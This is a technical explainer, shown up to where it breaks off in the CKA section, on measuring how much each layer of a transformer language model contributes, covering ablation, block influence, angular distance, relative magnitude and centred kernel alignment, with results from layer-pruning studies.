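# Measuring how much each layer of a transformer language model contributes: block influence, CKA, effective rank and gradient norms

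## What a transformer layer does and what its contribution could mean

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text by passing the text, encoded as vectors, through a stack of layers. There are usually a few dozen layers, which share one design but have separate weights. People who study these models, or want to make them smaller, often ask how much each layer matters. Four measurements can help answer this with little computation. Block influence (BI) measures how much a layer changes the direction of the vectors that pass through it. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two layers arrange the vectors for the same pieces of text. Effective rank measures roughly how many directions those vectors use, and the gradient norm measures how sensitive the model's prediction error is to small changes in a layer. The four can rank the same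 layers differently, largely because "contribution" has several meanings.

### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Each layer changes this vector only by adding to it, and its width stays fixed. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one depth is a hidden state. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) gives a short account of this view.

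A layer, or block, has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then takes the weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. The feed-forward sublayer, often called the MLP, works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original width.

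Most current models also normalise the input of each sublayer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. A common substitute, RMSNorm, leaves out the subtraction. With $h_l$ for the hidden states that enter layer $l$, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the layer in effect as

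$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{FeedForward}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

The state after the layer, $h_{l+1}$, equals the state before it, $h_l$, plus the attention output $a_l$ and the feed-forward output $m_l$. The layer's update is $a_l + m_l$, which equals $h_{l+1} - h_l$. Some models, including the Pythia family that researchers often use for this kind of work, run both sublayers at once on the same input, so $m_l$ does not depend on $a_l$, but the sum has the same form.

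After the last layer, the model normalises each hidden state once more, then uses a final matrix and a softmax function to turn it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Applying the last equation layer after layer shows that the final state equals the embedding plus the sum of all the updates. Each layer's share can't simply be read off this sum, because each update depends on the state that earlier layers produced. Removing one update therefore changes the later ones.

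### Pre-norm, post-norm and newer designs

The equations above describe the pre-norm design. The original transformer of 2017 was post-norm, meaning that it normalised the residual stream itself after each addition. For a sublayer $F$ with input $x$, the two designs are

$$\text{pre-norm: } x + F(\mathrm{Norm}(x)) \qquad \text{post-norm: } \mathrm{Norm}(x + F(x))$$

In a post-norm model, normalisation rescales the layer's input as well as what the sublayers add, so output minus input is not simply what the sublayers produced. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that post-norm models are awkward to train because the expected gradients near the output are large at the start of training, so the learning rate has to start very small and rise slowly. Pre-norm models do not have this problem. Modern language models typically use pre-norm,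 which keeps an uninterrupted additive path through the whole depth (*Hierarchical Residuals*, 2026).

The drawback of pre-norm is that hidden states grow with depth. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained pre-norm and post-norm models and tracked the variance of their hidden states. The variance stayed roughly constant with depth under post-norm. Under pre-norm it rose with depth, linearly early in training and exponentially later. Pre-norm models are also prone to massive activations, which are values far larger than the rest that appear in a few coordinates on a few tokens. Growth affects any measurement of layers because an update of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one. Csordás and colleagues point out that at initialisation all sublayer outputs have the same expected length, so later layers start with a smaller relative effect. Training can compensate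 by enlarging the weights of late layers, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, works against this.

A third design, which Kim and colleagues named Peri-LN, normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer: $x + \mathrm{Norm}(F(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))$. Variance then grows about linearly with depth. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use this design, and so does Gemma 3, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025). The residual path is still additive, so the update is still what the sublayer adds to $x$.

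Some of the largest recent open models depart further from the plain equations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters that use a form of hyper-connections. The single stream becomes several parallel streams, stacked in a matrix $X_l$, and a layer $F_l$ acts on them as

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

Here $A_l$ blends the streams into one input, $C_l$ distributes the output, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other, so even a layer whose output was zero would change the state. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GHC*, report that several recent models use a simpler version in which $B_l$ is the identity matrix. They also describe Attention Residuals, which let the model select what it takes from earlier depths. Kimi uses this mechanism in its 2.8-trillion-parameter model K3 (2026). Measuring layers in such models requires first choosing which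 stream, or which mixture of streams, counts as the hidden state. Most published layer measurements come from open-weight models with a single stream and at most about 70 billion parameters.

### The matrix of hidden states

To measure a layer, we run the model on a sample of text, called the calibration text, and record the hidden states at each depth. The hidden states at one depth form a matrix with one row per token and one column per coordinate, so a thousand tokens in a model of width 4,096 give a 1,000 by 4,096 matrix. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation this way for neural networks in general, with one row per input.

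Three of the four measures need only the matrices of hidden states, which have one row per token. Block influence compares each token's row with the same token's row one layer later. CKA compares how the rows relate to one another at two depths. Effective rank measures how evenly the contents of a single matrix spread over the available directions. The gradient norm requires the loss and a backward pass through the network.

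CKA and effective rank can be computed on different matrices, so it is worth checking which one a study used. Diehl Martinez and colleagues, for example, computed CKA on sublayer outputs, comparing different points in training, and effective rank on weight matrices and their gradients. Neither set of values is comparable with values computed from hidden states.

### Five meanings of contribution

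When someone writes that a layer contributes a lot, the claim may concern any of the following:

- the size or direction of the update, that is, how long the added vector is relative to the hidden state, or how far it turns that state
- the change in how tokens are arranged, for instance whether two tokens that were close together before the layer are still close after it
- the number of directions that the hidden states use
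- the sensitivity of the loss to small changes in the layer's weights or activations
- the loss that the model suffers when the layer is gone

Block influence measures how much a layer changes the direction of the hidden state, and CKA measures how much it changes the arrangement of the representations. Effective rank measures how many directions the representations use, and gradient norm measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the layer. Measuring the loss without a layer requires removing the layer.

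One of these properties can change without the others, even in very simple cases. If a layer rotated every hidden state by 90 degrees in the same way, each vector would point in a completely different direction, but the distances and angles between tokens would stay the same, as would the number of directions in use. If the update pointed exactly along the existing hidden state, the vector would get longer without turning. A layer could also raise the number of directions by adding a little noise that no later layer uses.

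Measurements of hidden states alone are an incomplete guide to what the model outputs. Klabunde and colleagues distinguish representational similarity, which concerns activations, from functional similarity, which concerns outputs. Neither implies the other, since two models can have similar activations but different outputs, or vice versa. Gradients do involve the output, but Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object that they are inherently local. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and removing a layer is a large one.

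### Ablation as the reference test

Ablation means disabling a part of the model and measuring how much worse the model gets. Researchers usually judge measures that need less compute by comparing them with ablation results. Li and Janson define a component's importance as the difference between the ablated model's loss and the intact model's loss.

The simplest variant for a whole layer is to skip it, setting $h_{l+1} = h_l$. In a pre-norm model, this is the same as replacing the layer's update with zero, because the residual connections carry the state past the missing layer. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) calls this "zero ablation". The same term can also describe a much more drastic intervention, as in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), which sets to zero the state that a block passes on for selected tokens, and so also erases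 what all the earlier layers had put there.

A third variant replaces the output with its average over some reference text, because later layers have learned to work with typical inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and is not inherently neutral. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later components inputs outside the range they received in training. The average is less likely to do that. Here too, the meaning of the result depends on what the average replaces. In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues replaced a token's entire residual stream with an average. This tests how long the model still needs information from that token, but it is little help in measuring any single layer's contribution.

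Li and Janson argue that ablation mixes two effects. It deletes the information that the component supplied, which is the effect we want to measure. But the replacement value can also introduce misleading information into the rest of the network, which they call spoofing. Their remedy, optimal ablation, searches for the constant replacement that does the least damage.

The damage itself can be expressed in several ways. The most common is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

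$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If removing a layer raises the average loss from 2.0 to 2.1, perplexity rises from about 7.4 to 8.2. Lad and colleagues also compare the ablated model with the intact one directly, measuring the divergence between their output probabilities and how often their top predictions agree.

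The other common outcome is accuracy on a task such as a multiple-choice test. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) defines a layer's relevance as the share of the model's advantage over random guessing that is lost when the layer is removed. If guessing scores 25%, the full model 75% and the model without the layer 65%, removal loses 10 of the 50 points above guessing, so the layer's relevance is 0.2. Relevance is negative if removing the layer improves accuracy. Accuracy changes only when the removal changes which answer the model ranks first, whereas perplexity changes with any shift in the probability of the correct token, so the layer that matters most by one measure may not be the one that matters most by the other.

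Spearman correlation is the usual way to compare a cheap measure with ablation. One ranks the layers by each, takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each layer and, if there are no ties among the $n$ layers, computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If a measure orders five layers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and ablation orders them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences sum to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. Because only ranks count, one extreme layer cannot dominate the result, but swapping two nearly useless layers lowers the correlation as much as swapping a useful layer with a vital one.

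Rank correlations also show how closely different ablation methods agree. Li and Janson tested attention heads and feed-forward sublayers of the small GPT-2 model on sentences where it must predict which of two people receives an object. Their reference method replaced a component's value with its value from a matched sentence with different names. Mean ablation had a rank correlation of 0.825 with this method, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, so on their account most of the apparent damage from zero ablation was spoofing.

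GPT-2 may be an unusually bad case. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation of individual units had a Pearson correlation of 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, the average activation was very close to zero, so the two kinds of ablation were nearly the same. Both comparisons concern parts smaller than a layer, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of removing a whole layer.

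### Why cheap measures are wanted

Computing time is the main obstacle to ablating every layer, even if ablation comes closest to what people usually mean by importance. With $T$ calibration texts, comparing the input and output of all layers takes $T$ forward passes, while removing each of $N$ layers in turn takes $N \times T$. Hinostroza and colleagues timed the removal of a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, recomputing the scores after each step. It took 8.64 minutes on average with the cosine measure behind block influence and 4.60 hours with accuracy. A gradient-based method took 10.37 hours, although in theory it requires only $T$ forward and $T$ backward passes, so a low number of passes does not guarantee a short run. They estimated that removing half of a 70-billion-parameter model with the accuracy method would take between 1.1 and 8.5 days on two high-end processors, depending on the calibration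 text.

Even that procedure removes one layer at a time and never restores a layer it has removed. The importance of a layer can change once another is gone, but there are more than ten million ways to choose 8 layers out of 32, too many to test them all.

A layer ranking that takes little compute is most commonly used for pruning, the removal of layers to make a model smaller and faster. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of vision models, lists several pruning methods that rely on cosine similarity. It also lists one that uses CKA to find the depth where representations settle, then removes the layers after it before adapting the model to a task. Rankings are also used to decide where to place adapters, small sets of new weights that are trained while the original model stays frozen. Unlike pruning, adapter placement depends on how much changing a layer would help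 on a new task, and a layer that the model cannot do without may still need no change.

Researchers also measure layers to describe how a model divides its work among them. Lad and colleagues skipped and swapped layers, and combined the results with other evidence to propose four stages: the model assembles tokens into words and names, builds up features of the text, converts these into candidate predictions, and finally sharpens the choice among them. They present the stages as a hypothesis, with fuzzy boundaries and some overlap between stages at times.

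## Block influence: how far a layer turns the hidden state

Block influence (BI) is one minus the average cosine similarity between the hidden states that enter a layer and those that leave it. A low score means that the layer barely changes the direction of the hidden states. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed BI as a way to find layers that could be deleted from a language model without retraining it, starting with the lowest-scoring layers. Engineers still use it this way. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues, 2026) shrank a Polish language model from 11 billion to 7.4 billion parameters by following Minitron, an NVIDIA compression method that usually uses BI to choose which whole layers to remove.

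### Computing the score

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. With $h_{l,t}$ for the state of token $t$ as it enters layer $l$, and $N$ for the number of tokens in the calibration text,

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{h_{l,t}\cdot h_{l+1,t}}{\|h_{l,t}\|\,\|h_{l+1,t}\|}$$

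We compute a layer's block influence by taking the cosine similarity between each token's hidden state before and after the layer, averaging over all tokens, and subtracting the average from one.

If a text had three tokens, with cosines of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.71, the average would be 0.88 and BI would be 0.12, most of it due to the third token. BI can range from 0, when no state turns, to 2, when every state reverses direction. In the two 7-billion-parameter models that Men and colleagues plotted, BI stays below about 0.5.

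The calibration text needs no labels. Men and colleagues used passages from PG19, a collection of books. Small samples are common. For example, Pandhare and Dhoka (2026) used 150 passages of 256 tokens each in *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models*. The choice of text can change which layers score lowest.

Pandhare and Dhoka also leave out the special token that some models place at the start of every text, because its activations are extreme outliers. They record the last layer's output before the model's final normalisation, which multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor and can therefore turn the vector. Recording the output after normalisation would wrongly attribute that change to the last layer.

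### What the score measures

The size of BI depends on the length of the layer's update and on its direction. Let $x$ be the state that enters the layer and $u$ the update. Write $r = \|u\|/\|x\|$ for the relative length of the update and $c$ for the cosine between $u$ and $x$. The dot product of $x$ with $x+u$ is $\|x\|^2(1+rc)$, and the length of $x+u$ is $\|x\|\sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}$, so

$$\cos(x,\,x+u) = \frac{1+rc}{\sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}}$$

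For small $r$, this gives a simple approximation for one token's contribution to BI:

$$1-\cos(x,\,x+u) \approx \frac{r^2(1-c^2)}{2}$$

The factor $1-c^2$ is the share of the update's squared length that is perpendicular to the hidden state. For small updates, BI is therefore about half the squared ratio of the perpendicular component's length to the hidden state's length.

If the update is entirely perpendicular to the hidden state ($c=0$), a relative length of 0.1 gives a score of 0.005 and a relative length of 0.5 gives 0.106. (The approximation would give 0.125 for the longer update, which is too long for the approximation to be accurate.) The second update is five times as long as the first but scores about 21 times as high, so a plot of BI makes layers look more unequal than a plot of update lengths would.

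Block influence is zero when a layer's update points in the same direction as the hidden state, regardless of the update's length. It is also zero when the update points in the opposite direction and is shorter than the hidden state.

For updates at other angles, the approximation gives the same value for $c$ and $-c$, but the exact formula does not. An update half as long as the state scores 0.055 when its cosine to the state is 0.5, and 0.134 when the cosine is −0.5. The opposing update shortens the state, so its perpendicular part turns the state further.

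### Why the score falls with depth in pre-norm models

Because $r$ is a ratio, BI depends on the length of the incoming state as well as on what the layer adds. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 1 perpendicular to its incoming state. The squared length of the state then grows by 1 at each layer. The first layer has a BI of 0.29, the tenth 0.047 and the thirtieth 0.016, although they all add vectors of the same length.

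Real pre-norm models resemble this example at the start of training. In an appendix to the first version of *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) start from a result by Xiong and colleagues that, with random initial weights, the expected squared length of the state after $L$ layers lies between $(1+L/2)d$ and $(1+3L/2)d$, where $d$ is the width of the model. The length therefore grows roughly as $\sqrt{L}$. The sublayer outputs do not grow with it, so $r$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, and the cosine between input and output approaches 1 with depth, whatever the direction of the updates. If the updates are nearly perpendicular to the state, the small-update formula implies that BI falls roughly as $1/L$.

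This argument covers only untrained models, but trained ones show a similar pattern. *Prune&Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that every layer of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B increases the magnitude of the hidden states, with the largest increase, over 70%, in the early layers. Men and colleagues trained a pre-norm and a post-norm model and found that layer inputs and outputs were more similar in the pre-norm one. The post-norm run became unstable after about 26 billion tokens, which limits the comparison to the early part of training. In *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), the deeper layers of the pre-norm baseline also turn the hidden state less. A late layer's low score may therefore depend as much on the magnitude of the hidden state it receives as on its own output.

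The last layer is an exception to the downward trend. Its score is typically high, and removing it does a lot of damage.

### Angular distance, relative magnitude and sublayer scores

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use the angle itself instead of its cosine. They also allow the two states to be any number of layers $n$ apart:

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l\cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

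Dividing by $\pi$ puts the result between 0 and 1. Gromov and colleagues compute this angular distance only for the last token of each text, because only that token's state can depend on the whole text. They then average over many texts. They did not expect the choice between angle and cosine to matter much.

For a single token, BI and angular distance rank layers in the same order, because a larger angle always means a smaller cosine. The rankings can differ once we average over several tokens. If one layer turns every token's hidden state by 20 degrees, its BI is 0.060 and its average angular distance is 0.111. If another turns three quarters of them by 5 degrees and the rest by 50, its BI is 0.092 and its average angular distance is 0.090. The second layer ranks higher by BI but lower by angular distance, because BI gives large turns more weight.

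Measuring across a span of layers is useful because turns do not simply add up. One layer may turn a state by 10 degrees and the next may reverse that turn. Both layers then have a positive BI, but together they leave the state's direction unchanged. To remove $n$ layers, Gromov and colleagues choose the $n$ consecutive layers with the smallest angular distance between their input and output. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) treats BI as the one-layer case of similarity measured over spans of every length.

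The span rule does not always choose better layers than ordinary BI. Chen and colleagues compared the two, using cosines for both, and averaged perplexity over three sets of text. With five layers removed from LLaMA-3-8B, perplexity was 27.6 for the span rule and 28.7 for BI. With seven removed, it was 2,839 for the span rule and 58 for BI. In LLaMA-2-7B the two rules gave identical perplexities, presumably because the layers with the lowest scores were already consecutive.

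Relative magnitude, which Samragh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *Weight Subcloning*, used before BI existed, compares lengths instead of directions. It is the length of the update divided by the length of the layer's output, or

$$\frac{\|u\|}{\|x+u\|} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}}$$

Samragh and colleagues found the lowest values in the middle layers of GPT language models and of vision transformers. Deleting or duplicating a single middle layer also raised the loss less than doing the same to a layer near either end.

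The following values, calculated from the formulas for a single token, show how the three measures respond to the same update.

| Relative length of update, $r$ | Cosine of update to state, $c$ | BI | Angular distance | Relative magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.447 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.106 | 0.378 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.134 | 0.167 | 0.577 |
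| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

The measures disagree mainly in the last two rows. A layer that only stretches or shrinks the state scores zero on BI and angular distance but can have a high relative magnitude.

Researchers also score the attention and feed-forward sublayers separately. The cosine is then between the state entering the sublayer and that state plus the sublayer's output, as *GatePrune* (2025) describes. Comparing the input with the sublayer's output alone would instead give the $c$ in the formulas above.

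Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *BlockPruner*, found that the sublayers of Llama-2-7B generally have lower scores than whole layers. They took this as a sign of more redundancy inside layers than between them. But lower scores would be expected anyway, since each sublayer supplies only part of the layer's update. If the two parts are small and perpendicular to each other and to the hidden state, their BI scores add up to the layer's score. A sublayer's score is therefore best compared with the scores of other sublayers.

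Different papers use the name "block influence" for different formulas. Some authors use it for the relative norm change, which is the length of the update divided by the length of the input, or $r$ in the notation above. Pandhare and Dhoka also compute that quantity but give it a separate name. Chen and colleagues define BI as the average cosine, without subtracting it from one, so a high score indicates a redundant layer.

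### The evidence in *ShortGPT*

Men and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama-2-7B and from Baichuan2-7B, a model trained mainly on Chinese text. Perplexity on PG19 rose little when they removed most of the middle and late layers, and much more when they removed an early layer or the last one. They plotted these perplexities against BI and reported a positive correlation, but gave no coefficient. A few extreme layers at the two ends can produce such a correlation by themselves, but pruning depends on how BI ranks the low-scoring layers in between. Hinostroza and colleagues later proved that a layer with an arbitrarily low cosine score can still be crucial.

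They examined the last layer of Llama-2-7B more closely by removing its two sublayers separately, again with text from PG19.

| Part removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention sublayer of the last layer | 7.65 |
| Feed-forward sublayer of the last layer | 12.35 |
| The whole last layer | 13.37 |

Almost all of the damage comes from losing the feed-forward sublayer. Men and colleagues suggest that this sublayer works with the output matrix as part of the classifier that chooses the next token. The attention sublayer matters slightly more than the second row shows, because removing it raises perplexity by 0.05 in the intact model but by 1.02 once the feed-forward sublayer is gone.

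#### Comparison with other orderings

Men and colleagues then removed increasing numbers of layers in four orders: first to last, last to first, lowest relative magnitude first, and lowest BI first. They tracked perplexity and accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. BI gave the best results overall, and relative magnitude came close. Removing layers from last to first did well on MMLU but poorly on perplexity.

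Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison between BI and relative magnitude on six models and got mixed results. They computed both scores on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, and removed 21% to 24% of each model. They then measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Perplexity, unpruned | Perplexity, BI | Perplexity, relative magnitude | Accuracy, BI | Accuracy, relative magnitude |
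|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 18.45 | 676.80 | 58.2% | 38.0% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 6.04 | 31.05 | 189.78 | 50.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.95 | 49.88 | 2,026.31 | 53.3% | 48.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.89 | 20.06 | 10.08 | 62.6% | 63.1% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 6.66 | 20.69 | 17.70 | 58.5% | 59.1% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 7.44 | 1,237.21 | 55.99 | 44.7% | 48.4% |

BI was better in all three 7-billion-parameter models, and relative magnitude was better in all three larger ones. Six models are too few to establish that size is the reason. But BI's advantage in *ShortGPT* does not hold for every model and calibration text, and using either measure to choose which layers to remove can have disastrous results.

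Pandhare and Dhoka compared BI with another useful baseline, ten random sets of layers, by measuring perplexity on Hindi, Marathi and Tamil text. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, removing the layers selected by BI raised perplexity less than removing the random sets did on average. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers, removing two or four layers selected by BI raised perplexity more than the random average, but removing six raised it less.

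#### Removing a quarter of the model

In its main experiment, *ShortGPT* removed the nine layers with the lowest BI from Llama-2-7B. These were layers 21 to 29, counting from 0, and held about 27% of the parameters. The average score on eleven multiple-choice tests fell from 50.17 to 43.91, so the pruned model kept 87.5% of the original score. Three other pruning methods kept between 70% and 80% at similar reductions. On MMLU, the score fell only from 45.39 to 43.96. Removing 10 of the 40 layers in Llama-2-13B lowered the MMLU score from 55.00 to 54.69.

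Random guessing would score about 25 on MMLU, so the pruned Llama-2-7B lost only about 7% of the original model's advantage over guessing. Results varied widely across the eleven tests that make up the average. The score fell from 71.26 to 53.02 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, but rose from 71.62 to 74.71 on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions.

Removing layers can raise perplexity sharply even when benchmark scores hold steady. Men and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of Llama-2-7B with its weights stored at lower precision. Removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78, which means the model became far worse at predicting ordinary text. Its score on MMLU, a test with four answer choices per question, barely changed, going from 43.17 to 43.35.

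Scores fell most on tasks that require the model to write out an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 15.69 to 1.60 and Llama-2-13B's from 28.89 to 2.35. Men and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate as the model generates one token after another.

In another variant, question tokens skip the selected layers but answer tokens pass through the whole model. Llama-2-7B then scored 14.71 on GSM8K, close to the original 15.69. The low-BI layers therefore matter much more for writing the answer than for reading the question. This result fits the explanation that errors accumulate, but it would also fit if each answer token needed those layers even without earlier mistakes.

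### Whether direction matters more than length

Men and colleagues chose cosine similarity over Euclidean distance, the length of the difference between two vectors, because most language models normalise the input of each sublayer. In their view, this makes the length of a hidden state matter less for the output than its direction. Euclidean distance depends on length, so it could bias the comparison between layers.

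The argument holds for the input of the next sublayer. Doubling a hidden state leaves its normalised version essentially unchanged, so the next sublayer computes the same output. But the model adds that output to the unnormalised state. Suppose the next update is perpendicular to the state and has length 5. If the state has length 10, the update turns it by about 27 degrees, for a BI of 0.106. If an earlier layer has stretched the state to length 15, the same update turns it by about 18 degrees, for a BI of 0.051. A layer that only stretches the state therefore has a BI of zero, yet it weakens the effect of every later layer on the direction of the stream. Stretching has no effect only after the last layer, where just the final normalisation and the output matrix follow.

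Chen and colleagues measured how much length matters. They removed seven layers of LLaMA-3-8B chosen by BI, which raised average perplexity from 8.54 to 58.43. They then multiplied the hidden states at each gap by a single number, the average growth in magnitude that the missing layer had produced. This restores the states' typical length but not their direction. Perplexity fell to 37.39, which undoes about two fifths of the increase. Length therefore matters to the damage, but the experiment does not show that a length-based score would have chosen better layers to remove.

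Plain Euclidean distance is harder to justify because hidden states grow with depth, so the same turn produces a larger distance in a late layer than in an early one. *ReplaceMe* (2025) compared cosine and Euclidean distance by removing every possible run of eight consecutive layers. Removing the run with the smallest cosine distance gave the highest accuracy, so the paper recommends cosine distance for choosing which layers to remove.

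Dividing the length of the update by the length of the state also corrects for growth with depth, and it reflects stretching, which the cosine ignores. Relative magnitude is a measure of this kind, so it is a fairer comparison for BI than Euclidean distance. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, BI did better on three of the six models and relative magnitude did better on the other three.

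## Centred kernel alignment: how far two layers arrange the same tokens alike

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two layers arrange the same tokens. It equals 1 when the similarities among tokens follow the same pattern in both layers, and 0 when the two patterns have nothing in common. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* for comparing layers within a network and across networks. Unlike block influence, which tracks each token separately, CKA measures whether pairs of tokens that are alike in one layer are also alike in the other.

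### Computing linear CKA

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the matrices of hidden states at two depths, with the same $n$ tokens as rows, in the same order. The computation has three steps.

1. Subtract from each column its mean, so that the tokens are centred on the origin. Call the results $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$.
2. Form the similarity matrices $K = \tilde X\tilde X^{\top}$ and $L = \tilde Y\tilde Y^{\top}$. Each has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of tokens $i$ and $j$.
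3. Multiply $K$ and $L$ entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two matrices:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity of $K$ and $L$, with each matrix treated as one long vector. It can't be negative, because neither $K$ nor $L$ has negative eigenvalues.

For example, four tokens in a model with only two coordinates might have the states (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) at the first depth. The next layer triples the first coordinate, which gives (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The column means are already zero. The dot products of the first token with all four tokens are 2, 0, 0 and −2 before the layer and 10, 8, −8 and −10 after it. Multiplying the matching dot products and adding the results gives 40. The other three tokens also give 40 each, so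 the numerator is 160. The denominator is $\sqrt{32}\times\sqrt{1312}$, about 204.9, so CKA is about 0.78.

The same number comes from a formula that works with coordinates instead of tokens:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|\tilde Y^{\top}\tilde X\|_F^2}{\|\tilde X^{\top}\tilde X\|_F\,\|\tilde Y^{\top}\tilde Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The choice between the formulas depends on memory. With 100,000 tokens, $K$ would have ten billion entries, while the coordinate matrices of a model of width 4,096 have about 17 million. With a few hundred texts, $K$ is smaller.

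The dot product is one possible kernel, or measure of similarity between tokens. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which falls off with distance and so gives more weight to near neighbours. The two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and nearly all later work uses the dot product, a version called linear CKA.

### What leaves the score unchanged

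CKA stays the same if we rotate or reflect all of one layer's states in the same way (which includes reordering their coordinates), multiply them all by the same positive number, or add the same vector to each. It changes when we stretch some directions more than others, as in the example above.

Some older measures, such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA), are unaffected by unequal stretching too. Kornblith and colleagues argued that this is a defect. They proved that any such measure gives the same value for all full-rank representations when a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are samples. With 1,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, for example, every pair of full-rank layers would get the same score.

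"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also reports a test on ten copies of a small image-recognition network, trained from different random starting weights. For each layer, each measure was used to find the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer at the same position. Linear CKA picked that layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the versions of CCA at most about 15%. In transformers, where all layers have the same width, every measure did reasonably well and linear CKA was not the best, so its large advantage appeared only in the image networks.

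Block influence and CKA respond differently to the same change. The table gives both values for a layer that makes only one change to its input.

| What the layer does | BI | CKA of input and output |
|---|---|---|
| Turns every state by 90 degrees in the same way | 1 | 1 |
| Adds the same vector to every state | usually above 0 | 1 |
| Doubles every state | 0 | 1 |
| Lengthens some tokens' states more than others | 0 | usually below 1 |
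| Stretches one coordinate for all tokens | usually above 0 | usually below 1 |

A high BI together with a CKA near 1 therefore suggests that the layer moved the tokens as a group.

### How much each direction counts

The principal directions of a layer are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the tokens vary along them. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of $X$ along its $i$-th direction, and let $u_i$ be the list of the tokens' coordinates along that direction, scaled to length 1. Let $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ be the same quantities for $Y$. Then

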